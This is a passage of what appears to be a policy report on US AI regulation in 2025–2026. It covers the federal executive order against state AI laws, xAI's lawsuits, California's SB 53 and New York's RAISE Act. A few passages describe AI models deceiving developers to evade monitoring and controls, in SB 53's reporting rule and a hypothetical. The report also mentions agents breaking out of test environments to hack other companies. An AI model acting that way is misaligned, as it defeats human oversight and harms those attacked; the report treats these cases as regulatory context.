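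The defense bill was an attractive vehicle for preemption because Congress passes one every year and members dislike voting against it. But it needed 60 votes in the Senate, and therefore some Democrats, while the budget bill had needed only Republican votes. Trump was now asking for a federal standard as well as an end to state laws, which answered one of the objections from July. But Congress had no agreed standard to put in the bill, and negotiators could hardly write one in the few weeks left in the year. Congress passed the defense bill without preemption. Ropes & Gray's *Examining the Landscape and Limitations of the Federal Push* (2026) counts this as the second time in a year that Congress had declined to override state AI laws.

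The White House had prepared an executive order as an alternative. A draft leaked in November, while the defense bill was still under discussion, and the Institute for Law & AI found the final version "extremely substantively similar" to the draft.

### What the December 2025 order can and cannot do

Trump signed the order on December 11, with Cruz beside him. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), gives instructions to federal officials and repeals no state law. Each instruction has a legal limit.

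| Who must act | Instruction | Deadline | Limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Justice Department | Set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws | January 10, 2026 | A court must agree that the law is invalid |
| Commerce Department | Publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws | March 11, 2026 | Being on the list does not affect a law's validity |
| Commerce Department | Make states with listed laws ineligible for some broadband money | March 11, 2026 | Only as far as federal law allows |
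| All agencies | Consider withholding discretionary grants from states that pass or enforce such laws | None | Congress must have left the agency room to add the condition |
| FCC | Consider a federal disclosure standard for AI models that preempts state laws | 90 days after the list | The FCC has only the powers Congress gave it |
| Federal Trade Commission | Explain when its ban on deceptive practices preempts state laws that make models alter truthful outputs | March 11, 2026 | A policy statement does not bind courts |
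| White House advisers | Draft a law that preempts conflicting state laws | None | Congress must pass it |

The task force can sue over state laws that are "inconsistent" with the president's policy of a minimally burdensome national framework, but it needs a separate legal argument in court. The order suggests two. The task force could claim that existing federal regulations preempt a state law, though hardly any of those regulations cover frontier models. Or it could claim that the law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, but the Supreme Court made that argument harder to win in its 2023 decision on California's pork rules.

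Money may give the administration more leverage than lawsuits. The broadband provision applies to "non-deployment" funds, the part of a state's broadband grant that does not pay for building networks. For other grants, a state with an offending law could still qualify by signing a binding agreement not to enforce it while the funding lasts. A state might sign even if the law would survive in court, because a lawsuit takes years and the state needs the grant now. But the Constitution also limits spending conditions. Congress controls federal spending, so a state could sue an agency that adds a condition Congress did not authorize.

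The order's exemptions for laws on child safety, data center infrastructure and the state's own use of AI apply only to the legislation that White House advisers were to draft, not to the task force, the list of state laws or the funding conditions. The child safety exemption looks like a response to the defeat in July. It could help win votes for a future bill, but the Justice Department remains free to challenge a child safety law in the meantime.

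Parts of the order match what companies had asked for. In it, the administration criticized a "patchwork" of state regimes as a burden on start-ups and raised the possibility of a single federal disclosure standard. But it also accused states of requiring companies to "embed ideological bias" in their models, and cited Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination as the example. OpenAI and Google had based their requests for preemption on innovation and national security. The complaint about ideology came mainly from the administration, and it determined which state law the Justice Department attacked first.

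Six months after the order, states were regulating AI more, according to *Trump tried to block state AI regulations, but some states are forging* (Levy, 2026), with bills on children's chatbots, AI in employment and catastrophic risk. Lawmakers had retreated from some broader proposals, especially on bias. Levy attributes that retreat to governors who had vetoed or derailed earlier bills as too hard on the industry. Some of those vetoes, such as Newsom's in 2024, came well before the order.

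In March 2026, the White House issued a legislative framework, and Congress turned to new bills. In June, Jung concluded in a piece for the Washington Legal Foundation, a pro-business legal group, that preempting state laws would still take a bipartisan compromise.

### xAI and the Justice Department against Colorado

Colorado's AI Act was an unusual target for a frontier developer because it concerned discrimination by software that makes important decisions about people and had little to do with catastrophic risk. Governor Jared Polis signed it in May 2024 with open misgivings. In May 2025, he and other leading Colorado Democrats, including Phil Weiser, the attorney general who would have to enforce the act, asked the legislature to delay it until January 2027. By April 9, 2026, when xAI sued Weiser over the act in federal court, the legislature had delayed it only until June 30.

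xAI made four constitutional claims, which Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* sets out. It said the act compelled speech and discriminated between viewpoints, burdened interstate commerce, was too vague, and denied equal protection. On April 24 the Justice Department moved to join the case, the first time it had intervened against a state AI law, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). The court allowed it to do so, as Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ intervenes in lawsuit challenging Colorado's algorithmic discrimination law* (2026) reported.

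The Justice Department relied only on equal protection. The act made companies guard against unintentional differences in how their products treated groups defined by race or sex, and the department argued that this pushed developers to take those characteristics into account. It also objected that the act allowed deliberate differences in treatment meant to increase diversity or "redress historical discrimination", a phrase Proskauer quotes from the complaint.

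This argument is of little use against frontier safety laws, because a duty to publish a safety framework or report an accident does not require a developer to consider anyone's race or sex. xAI's claims about compelled speech and interstate commerce could apply to such laws, because they force companies to publish information and they regulate developers in other states. But the government did not adopt those claims in Colorado, so even a complete victory on its own argument would have left most frontier regulation in place.

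xAI, the Justice Department and Weiser jointly asked the court to suspend the case's deadlines because the legislature might replace or amend the act. Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung agreed on April 27. His order protected companies from penalties and investigation for any violation up to 14 days after a ruling on a preliminary injunction, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction*. xAI would request that injunction or amend its complaint within 28 days of Colorado adopting new legislation or rules to implement the act, HR Dive (2026) reported.

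Colorado replaced the act in May. *xAI v. Weiser* (Gibson, 2026), a case summary dated June 1, still listed the lawsuit as ongoing. The replacement removed much of what xAI and the Justice Department had objected to, so they got most of what they wanted in practice without a judgment.

It is less clear how much of that result the lawsuit caused. For a year before xAI sued, Colorado's leaders had wanted to delay and rework the act, so the new law may have passed anyway. The suit did make waiting safer for companies, because Weiser agreed not to enforce the act in the meantime. It may also have given legislators a reason to finish before the June deadline. The administration kept using the old act as an example. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reports that a July 2026 federal proposal on state AI laws still singled out Colorado's ban on algorithmic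 discrimination, which the state had already repealed.

xAI did worse in states that defended their laws. In December 2025 it sued over a California law that makes developers disclose information about their training data. A district court refused to block the law, and xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit. In July 2026 it sued Minnesota over a ban on "nudification" tools, which generate realistic nude images of real people. The law carries penalties of $500,000 per violation. The Justice Department filed in support of xAI, according to Constantin (2026), in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*, although sexual deepfakes were the kind of harm that had helped turn Republicans against the moratorium a year earlier.

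The Minnesota court denied a preliminary injunction on September 4. Its main reasons were xAI's delay of about three months in suing after the law passed and the lack of irreparable harm, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. xAI filed a notice of appeal the same day.

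## California's SB 53: the first frontier transparency law

Scott Wiener's second frontier AI bill, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), asked much less of developers than the one Governor Newsom had vetoed. After the veto, Newsom convened an expert group, whose June 2025 report favored transparency, incident reporting and independent evaluation. SB 53 put much of that into law, and Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025 (Office of the Governor of California, 2025). The law mostly lets developers decide how to keep their models safe, but it requires them to publish their approach and follow it.

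### What the law requires

As enacted, SB 53 applies to frontier developers, meaning anyone who trains a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning (GovBuddy, *SB 53*, 2025). Most of the duties fall only on large frontier developers, whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeds $500 million.

The law addresses "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. The law excludes risks from information that people could easily find elsewhere.

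A large frontier developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the company decides that a model could be catastrophically dangerous, how it uses outside testers, how it protects unreleased models from theft, and how it manages the risks of using its own models internally. The law sets no minimum standard for any of these, so a company with weak safeguards can comply by describing them accurately. But a company breaks the law if it doesn't carry out a test or safeguard it has promised. Developers must review their frameworks every year. They can lower their standards, but they must publish any material change, and the reasons for it, within 30 days.

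With each new model, a large frontier developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk and the role of outside evaluators. It can include this information in the system card that companies already publish. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, the developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use of its models. It may redact published documents to protect trade secrets or security, but must describe and justify the redactions.

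All frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The definition is narrow. The theft of a model counts only if it results in death or injury, so a developer might not have to report a leak of its most dangerous model until someone is hurt. The main exception is that developers must report a model that deceives them to get around controls, even if this harms nobody, provided that it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially raises catastrophic risk.

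Employees who work on these risks may report a specific and substantial danger, or a violation of the law, to the Attorney General, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. The developer may not retaliate or use a contract to silence them. If an employee shows that a report contributed to a dismissal or other reprisal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway. Large frontier developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

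The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large frontier developer that breaks its own framework, misleads the public about it, or fails to publish a required document or report an incident. That is only about 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for a company just above the revenue threshold, but the state can act without waiting for harm or an imminent threat, which the final version of SB 1047 would have required. Smaller frontier developers must report incidents and publish basic facts about their models, but the penalty clause does not apply to them.

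From 2027 the state's Department of Technology will recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions. It cannot change them itself, so an outdated threshold will stay in force until the legislature acts. SB 53 also overrides city and county rules adopted in 2025 or later on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, which gives developers the uniformity within California that they wanted Congress to provide nationally.

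The law lets a federal standard replace a state duty only for incident reporting. The Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting requirements are substantially equivalent to or stricter than California's. A developer can then declare that it will meet the federal standard instead, which counts as complying with the state's reporting requirements. After that declaration, failing to meet the federal standard violates California law. If the federal standard later becomes too weak, the office must withdraw the designation.

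### What California gave up

SB 53 has none of SB 1047's direct limits on what a developer may build or release. It does not require developers to be able to shut a model down, or to hold back a model that poses an unreasonable risk. It also does not require cloud companies to check who is renting their largest computing clusters, and it gives developers 15 days to report most incidents, instead of the 72 hours in SB 1047.

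Lawmakers also weakened SB 53 during 2025. In its analysis of the bill as amended on September 5 (*SB 53*, 2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists the changes and attributes them to opponents' concerns.

| Subject | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 earlier in 2025 | SB 53 as enacted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Financial threshold for the main duties | $100 million training cost | $100 million revenue | $500 million revenue |
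| Third-party audits | Yearly from 2026 | From 2030 | None |
| Maximum penalty | 10 percent of the cost of training compute, 30 percent for repeat violations | $10 million | $1 million per violation |
| Whistleblower protection for contractors | Yes | Yes | No |
| Who can change which developers or models are covered | A state agency, for the computing thresholds | The Attorney General | The legislature |

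Removing the audit requirement probably weakened the bill most. Without audits, nobody outside a company routinely checks whether it follows its framework, so the Attorney General will depend heavily on insiders coming forward. The amendments also removed whistleblower protection for contractors, who are many of the outsiders who see a company's safety work up close. Newsom's experts had stressed independent evaluation, so the legislature departed from the report it was implementing when it dropped the audits.

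The enacted law is close to the version of SB 1047 that Anthropic proposed in July 2024. It is even consistent with three Anthropic requests that lawmakers largely refused at the time, concerning the reporting deadline, cloud customer checks and contractors. But it omits the costliest part of Anthropic's offer, shared liability for a catastrophe. The similarity suggests that Anthropic's model of regulation prevailed, though Newsom's experts had also recommended transparency, and trade associations were pressing for a lighter bill.

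The Senate passed an earlier version of the bill 37–0. It approved the final version 29–8 on September 13, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). The final version was narrower but drew more votes against it, as had happened with SB 1047.

### OpenAI's request to Newsom

On August 11, while the bill was before the Assembly, OpenAI's Chris Lehane sent Newsom a letter titled *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025). He asked California to treat frontier developers as compliant with its requirements if they "sign onto a parallel regulatory framework", such as the European Union's Code of Practice, or "enter into a safety-oriented agreement" with a relevant federal agency. The letter does not name SB 53, but it refers to requirements that California was considering.

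OpenAI was already close to qualifying. It had announced a week earlier that it would sign the European code, and it had committed to letting CAISI evaluate its models for capabilities that affect national security. The request resembled the trade OpenAI had proposed to the White House in March, except that California would grant the relief, without an act of Congress.

A hypothetical case shows why the words "sign" and "enter into" matter. Suppose a large frontier developer has promised in its safety framework that outside biologists will test every new model before release. It also has an agreement with CAISI, which tests its models for hacking ability. In March, the developer falls behind schedule and releases a model without the biologists' test. In April, it discovers that the model has been deceiving its engineers to avoid monitoring, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more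 likely. The developer tells nobody for two months.

Under SB 53, the Attorney General could seek up to $1 million each for the skipped test and the missing report. The rule in OpenAI's letter would require the state to treat the company as compliant because it had signed a federal agreement, even if that agreement covered neither biology nor incident reports. CAISI might object or stop working with the company, but its testing is voluntary and it could not impose California's penalties.

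If California had designated a federal rule requiring incident reports within ten days, and the company had chosen to follow it, the two-month silence would have broken the federal rule and therefore state law. State law would still govern the skipped test, because SB 53 defers to federal rules only on incident reporting. OpenAI's proposal and the enacted clause are both forms of compliance by equivalence, but California requires a developer to meet the other standard, while OpenAI asked in its letter only that a developer sign on to one.

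Nathan Calvin, by then general counsel of Encode, a small nonprofit that sponsored SB 53, argued that OpenAI's proposal would have gutted the bill. In *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law*, Goldman (2025) reported Calvin's view that it could have exempted OpenAI and other major developers from key safety and transparency requirements. Read literally, the letter supports him, because OpenAI didn't ask the state to compare the duties one by one or specify what should happen if a developer signs the European code and then ignores it. Lawmakers could have added such conditions when drafting.

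OpenAI had a reasonable case against duplicate requirements. Lehane argued that the European code already contained requirements similar to many that California was considering, so a second set would add inconsistency and cost. He also argued that federal testers can use sensitive information and national security expertise that a state lacks, so a state interested in safety should encourage companies to work with them. OpenAI (2025) published the request the next day, repeating its warning about a patchwork of state rules.

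Lehane was right about testing, but under SB 53 the state collects documents and reports and does not test models. An agreement to test models for national security risks would not necessarily produce those documents or reports. His point about duplication is stronger where two governments want the same document in different forms. But SB 53 already accepted existing system cards, and in May 2026 OpenAI covered the Californian and European requirements in a single framework. California could also have let companies meet individual duties by following the European code, provided that breaking the code would break state law. That would have removed most of the duplication and kept the state's power to enforce.

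After Newsom signed the law, Lehane wrote that OpenAI had "worked to improve" it and that the final version offered a clearer path to harmonizing with federal standards. The incident-reporting clause lends some support to this, since it allows a federal standard to take the place of a state one. Following the European code does not exempt a developer, though, and neither does a testing agreement by itself. OpenAI's letter may have influenced the clause, but California rejected most of the company's requests.

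### Anthropic's endorsement and the companies' associations

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on September 8, three days after lawmakers weakened it. Nolan (2025), in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*, called Anthropic the only major AI lab to back the bill. Anthropic (2025) still said that frontier safety was "best addressed at the federal level", but argued that AI development would not pause while Washington tried to agree. It wrote that the bill would formalize what it and many other frontier companies, including Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft, already did. Its main argument was that, without a law, competition could push companies to cut back on safety work and disclosure.

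By that account the law would place little burden on Anthropic, so its support is only modest evidence that it would accept one. But Anthropic also asked for more than the bill contained, including more detail from developers about their tests and a way for regulators to update the rules, a power lawmakers had just taken away from the Attorney General. Its endorsement did not mention the audits that lawmakers had removed at the same time. In December, Anthropic became the first major developer to publish its plan for complying with the law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025).

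Meta and OpenAI had not endorsed the bill, but both welcomed it after Newsom signed it. Meta called the law "a positive step" toward balanced regulation, according to KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*. OpenAI told reporters it was pleased that the state had created a path toward "harmonization with the federal government", according to Fortune (2025). In 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law.

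Trade associations were much more hostile. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed SB 53 outright. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) opposed it unless lawmakers amended it further. CCIA and the Chamber of Progress later urged Newsom to veto it. Tech Policy Press' *California signed a landmark AI safety law* pointed out that some of the developers that had welcomed or endorsed the bill were members of such groups. Google's position is less clear. It belonged to the Chamber of Progress, according to Bloomberg Government, as did Apple and Amazon, but membership doesn't show that Google wanted a veto.

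The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and CCIA objected to the bill in a joint letter, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted at length. They wanted the law to regulate models by risk, regardless of the developer's size, and cited the Chinese company DeepSeek as proof that a small firm can build a powerful model. Newsom's experts had made the same point. The associations also feared that hackers could obtain the confidential risk summaries, objected to $1 million penalties for paperwork errors, and asked for at least 60 days to correct violations. They thanked Wiener for the September amendments, but he kept the revenue threshold and added no correction period.

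### OpenAI's subpoenas to advocacy groups

In August 2025, a sheriff's deputy came to Calvin's home at dinnertime and served him with a subpoena from OpenAI. Encode, which had three full-time employees, received one too. Elon Musk was suing OpenAI over its nonprofit mission and governance, and Encode had filed a brief supporting some of his arguments.

Calvin waited until October 10, after Newsom had signed SB 53, to publish his account. He accused OpenAI of using the Musk case as a pretext to intimidate its critics while lawmakers were still debating the bill. He said Musk did not fund Encode and had nothing to do with SB 53.

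OpenAI's Jason Kwon replied the same day, saying that Encode had sided with Musk without fully disclosing its funding. He wrote that OpenAI wanted to know whether a commercial rival was involved and that subpoenas were a routine way to find out. He added, "We did not oppose SB53," and said OpenAI had only commented on how to harmonize the bill with other standards.

Kwon also published the subpoena's nine requests, and *OpenAI #15*, a sharply critical commentary by the blogger thezvi, reproduces them. Most concern Musk, Meta or Encode's funding. The seventh is for "All Documents and Communications concerning SB 53 or its potential impact on OpenAI", including any involving Musk. Because it is not limited to Musk, it would cover Calvin's messages to legislators about the bill. Kwon said lawyers typically start with broad wording and narrow it in negotiation.

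Michael Page, a former litigator who had worked at OpenAI, disputed that this was routine. He wrote that companies very rarely subpoena nonprofits for filing such briefs, and that Encode's brief had already disclosed who paid for it. Three of the other groups OpenAI subpoenaed had filed no brief in the case. Page had worked with several of the groups, so he was not a neutral observer. *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* reported that at least seven nonprofits had disclosed subpoenas.

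The groups Page listed had all campaigned against OpenAI's plan to restructure. According to Kwon, the subpoena to one of them, the Midas Project, did not mention SB 53. The restructuring therefore explains the subpoenas as a whole better than the bill does. But in its request to Encode, OpenAI still demanded an advocate's communications about pending legislation. SB 53 protects whistleblowers, and whatever OpenAI intended, the threat of disclosure could discourage its current or former employees from talking to the bill's sponsors. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great" and urged the company not to become "a frightening power".

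Encode refused to hand over documents, and Calvin said OpenAI never responded to Encode's objection. There is no sign that the subpoena changed the bill. Kwon's claim that OpenAI did not oppose SB 53 is formally defensible, since the Assembly committee did not name OpenAI among the opponents. But OpenAI had asked for a rule that could have excused it from the bill's requirements.

### David Sacks and the charge of regulatory capture

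Anthropic's support for the law drew an attack from the White House. On October 14, David Sacks, a venture capitalist serving as Trump's AI adviser, accused the company of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He called it "principally responsible" for a frenzy of state regulation that was damaging start-ups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*).

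Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, said that AI safety groups were using their influence in California to "sneak in AI laws for the entire country". He had a point about the law's reach, but Newsom was open about it. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* says the governor's signing statement presented the law as a blueprint for other states while federal rules were lacking. Congress could also override the law.

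Dario Amodei answered a week later in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei, 2025). He repeated that Anthropic preferred a federal standard but could not wait for Congress. He wrote that harming start-ups would make no sense because they were among Anthropic's most important customers. He also said that Anthropic had supported the exemption for companies below $500 million in revenue and had proposed an early version of it.

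SB 53 offers little support for Sacks's claim about start-ups. The law had not yet taken effect, and few start-ups would train a model large enough for it to cover. Those that did would not face its civil penalties, but they would have some duties, so Amodei overstated the exemption when he said the law applied only to the very largest companies. Andreessen Horowitz's head of government affairs criticized SB 53 but granted that it had thoughtful provisions for start-ups. The trade associations had complained that it was too lenient toward small developers.

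Calling Anthropic "principally responsible" also leaves out the people who did most to produce the law. Wiener wrote it, three advocacy groups sponsored it, and Newsom's experts supplied its main ideas. Anthropic endorsed the bill when the text was nearly final, though its 2024 proposals and its early version of the revenue exemption suggest that it had influenced the bill before then. Anthropic also stood to gain, because it already did most of what the law would require of its competitors. One of the three leaders of Newsom's expert group, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, later agreed to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. This is weak evidence that Anthropic influenced the group's report, which was finished in June 2025, though it will look bad to anyone who already suspects regulatory capture.

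SB 53 mainly makes large companies disclose their safety practices and keep their promises, and Anthropic wanted it to require more detail. The charge of regulatory capture would be more convincing if Anthropic had used the law to keep competitors out, or had obtained rules that left the public worse off. A fairer criticism is that the law requires too little of Anthropic and its largest rivals.

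Anthropic still faced an administration that distrusted it. On December 4, Amodei met Trump officials and senators from both parties in Washington to repair relations, according to *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on relationship-repair tour in DC* (Jones, 2025). A week later, Trump signed his executive order against state AI laws.

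## New York's RAISE Act: a bill rewritten after it passed

New York became the second state with a frontier AI law eight days after Trump signed his order against state AI laws. Its legislature had passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, sponsored by Democrats Assembly Member Alex Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes, on June 12, 2025, more than three months before Newsom signed SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act on December 19, but only after legislative leaders agreed to replace its text the following year. Both texts are public, so readers can see exactly what changed after the legislature had voted and lobbyists could concentrate on the governor.

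### How chapter amendments work

A New York governor who dislikes part of a bill can offer to sign it if legislators promise to pass a second bill, called a chapter amendment, that changes it. *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025) reports that Hochul uses this procedure often. Legislators who refuse her terms risk a veto. She also controls much of the timing, because her deadline starts only when she asks the legislature to send her the bill, and she waited until December with the RAISE Act.

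On December 9, Hochul sent the sponsors a marked-up copy that replaced the entire bill with language taken almost word for word from SB 53, according to City & State's *Hochul and legislative leaders play game of chicken with AI regulations* (2025). Legislators took this as a final offer and expected a veto if they refused. Ten days later, they had won back several provisions, and Hochul signed the June text on the understanding that it would later be changed.

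The Senate, which had passed the stronger bill almost unanimously, approved the replacement 58–1 in January, and Hochul signed it on March 27, 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026*. The June text was due to take effect 90 days after the December signing, so on a literal reading it was in force for about a week in March before the amendment postponed the effective date to January 1, 2027.

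### The June text and the final law

The table compares the bill that passed in June, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), with the amended law, the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*.

| Subject | Passed in June 2025 | Final law | Moved toward California's law? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who has the main duties | Developers that have spent over $100 million on computing power to train frontier models | Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Yes |
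| Smaller models trained to copy a frontier model | Covered above $5 million in computing costs | No separate rule | Yes |
| Releasing unsafe models | Banned if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No ban | Yes |
| Independent audit | None | None | No change; California has none either |
| Scale of harm | At least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage | Yes |
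| Incidents to report | Critical harm, or events showing an increased risk of it | Mostly events that have already hurt someone | Yes |
| Reporting deadline | 72 hours | 72 hours | No; California allows 15 days |
| Maximum fines | $10 million, then $30 million for repeat violations | $1 million, then $3 million | Mostly; California's limit is $1 million |
| Who oversees developers | The Attorney General and the state's homeland security division | A new office in the Department of Financial Services; the Attorney General still sues | No; the office has broader powers than California's |

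The new coverage test favors companies that have raised a lot of money but earned little. Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* gave the example of Safe Superintelligence, a start-up led by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, which was thought to be training large models without selling anything. As in California, frontier developers with low revenue have lighter duties and do not face the Attorney General's fines. The clause on knowledge distillation, or copying from other models, was aimed at companies such as China's DeepSeek.

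The largest concession was dropping the ban on releasing models that are too dangerous. The June text, like SB 1047, would have let the state go to court over such a model. Under the final law, as under SB 53, a company must withhold one only if it has committed to doing so in its own safety framework.

The 72-hour deadline is much shorter than California's, and the sponsors presented it as a victory, but it now applies to far fewer events than it did in the June text. Under that text, if thieves copied a frontier model's weights, the numbers that make it work, the developer would have had three days to report the theft if it clearly raised the risk of critical harm. Under the final law, as under SB 53, the developer need not report the theft until someone is hurt.

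The final law has a similar gap for AI agents that break out of test environments and hack other companies, as several did in 2026. The June text required developers to report a model acting on its own, "other than at the request of a user", if this showed an increased risk of critical harm. Under the final law, developers would normally have to report a break-in that injured nobody only if the model had deceived its developer to get around controls and had materially raised catastrophic risk.

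The legislators' other gains were more useful. According to City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025), they changed the governor's draft so that developers must describe in detail how they "handle" risks, rather than how they "approach" them. Companies must also report an incident once they reasonably believe it has occurred. The new office may matter more than either change. Large frontier developers pay its costs, and it can write rules, including new reporting and publication requirements. In California, most such changes would need a new law.

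Unlike California's SB 53, which protects employees who report dangers, the RAISE Act has no whistleblower provisions.

### No independent audit

Several published accounts get the audit question wrong. Davis Wright Tremaine's alert on the signing, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), listed an annual independent audit among the act's requirements. eWeek's *AI Accountability Takes Center Stage as New York Approves RAISE Act* reported that the bill sent to Hochul required third-party audits. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) said that New York passed an audit requirement and then removed it after months of negotiation and heavy industry influence.

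Neither the final law nor the bill that passed in June requires an independent audit. Under the final law, a large frontier developer must describe how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and summarize how far outside evaluators were involved with each new model, but no independent party has to check whether the developer follows its framework. Davis Wright Tremaine also wrote in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (July 2026) that neither California nor New York requires independent audits.

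Hochul did not remove the audit requirement. The confusion probably comes from the bill's first version, introduced in the New York State Senate in March 2025, which required large developers to hire an outside auditor every year and publish a redacted report. It also protected whistleblowers and set fines as a percentage of the cost of computing power. All three provisions were gone by June 9, when the sponsors filed the version that passed three days later.

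Companies may have influenced that earlier change, but the exchanges Bores described to Transformer do not explain it. He said that he gave the leading AI companies a draft about a year before the governor's decision and a second before introducing the bill, and that some replied with "very substantive engagement". Those exchanges came before March, when the audit was still in the text, and it was removed only later.

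### Who lobbied Hochul, and for what

Some opponents, including the technology trade associations NetChoice and the Chamber of Progress, asked Governor Hochul to veto the bill. The American Innovators Network, a lobbying group backed by Andreessen Horowitz, ran the most visible campaign. Transformer found that the network had signed contracts worth more than $250,000 with lobbying firms in New York that year and spent over $100,000 on digital advertising against the RAISE Act and other state bills. Some of the advertisements supplied a form letter to send to the governor. Bloomberg Government's *Tech Groups Ramp Up Lobbying With NY Gov. Hochul on AI Measure* (2025) reported that in November NetChoice and the network were still pressing her to reject the bill.

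Other opponents wanted New York to match California's law. Tech:NYC, which represents the city's technology industry, argued publicly that this would create a national standard while Congress did nothing. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) reported that AI companies and start-ups were making the same request, but did not name them. Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025) reported that Google's parent, Alphabet, and Meta had concentrated their lobbying spending on bills like the RAISE Act. That shows the bill mattered to them, but not whether they wanted a veto, California's text or something else.

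More than 150 parents wrote to Hochul on December 12, three days after the redline, urging her to sign the bill without changes, according to *Parents call for New York governor to sign landmark AI safety bill* (Field, 2025). Labor groups, some investors and the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton also backed the bill, as did the Tech Oversight Project (2025), which campaigns against large technology companies.

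Both sides raised money for Hochul's re-election. David Dayen reported in The American Prospect that Tech:NYC and the venture capitalist Ron Conway, who had opposed the bill for months, held fundraisers for her shortly before the redline. Bores also held one, which raised $250,000, according to Issie Lapowsky in Transformer.

The requests for a veto failed, but Hochul's redline adopted California's text almost completely, as requested, and most of that text remained in the final law. Her draft may even have gone further than Tech:NYC wanted, which would mean she was not simply passing on the group's edits. Lapowsky's anonymous sources said that the group had told legislators it preferred some of the RAISE Act's wording to SB 53's, and that the governor's draft ignored those preferences.

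### Why Hochul rewrote the bill

Hochul gave two reasons for the rewrite. In her approval message, she complained that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", and in her press release she welcomed a "unified benchmark" for the leading technology states. The second reason fits the timing, since California had no frontier AI law for New York to match when the legislature voted in June. By December California had passed one, and the largest developers were already preparing to comply with it.

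A wish for consistency explains the shared definitions and the common list of subjects for safety frameworks, but not the smaller fines, since a company can write one framework for both states whether the penalty for ignoring it is $1 million or $10 million. The release ban would not have required a second set of documents either, although Hochul's complaint about specificity has some merit there, because the bill never defined an "unreasonable" risk. Reducing the fines and dropping the ban made the law easier on developers without making compliance much more uniform.

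Bores blamed political pressure. Leading the Future, a super PAC funded by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was already attacking his campaign for Congress. He told Rolling Stone that he saw the attacks as "a message to the governor", according to Fox News. One of Lapowsky's sources had the same "gut reaction". But the first advertisement appeared in the same week as the redline, and Hochul's staff had probably started a complete rewrite before then. The super PAC had announced in November that it would target Bores, so the threat could still have influenced Hochul. Her spokesperson said donations had no effect on her decisions.

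Some of Dayen's sources gave a more cynical explanation: Hochul let the bill sit for months so she could raise money from both sides. Her fundraising is consistent with that explanation, which would account for the delay better than for her choice of text.

Federal action is the least convincing explanation. Trump was promising his order in the week of the redline and signed it two days later. A copy of California's law would have given the Justice Department little new to challenge, but this protection was limited because the department could sue California too. Hochul then signed the act eight days after the order and promoted it as an answer to Washington's inaction, which a governor trying to avoid a confrontation would be unlikely to do.

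Industry pressure and the wish to match California are harder to separate, because much of the industry wanted New York to match California. SB 53 let Hochul grant that request and still sign an AI safety law. The lower fines suggest that she also wanted a lighter law, and the lobbying is a likely reason. Legislators then restored part of what she had cut, so the companies' influence had limits even at this late stage.

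### What the companies said, and what happens in January 2027

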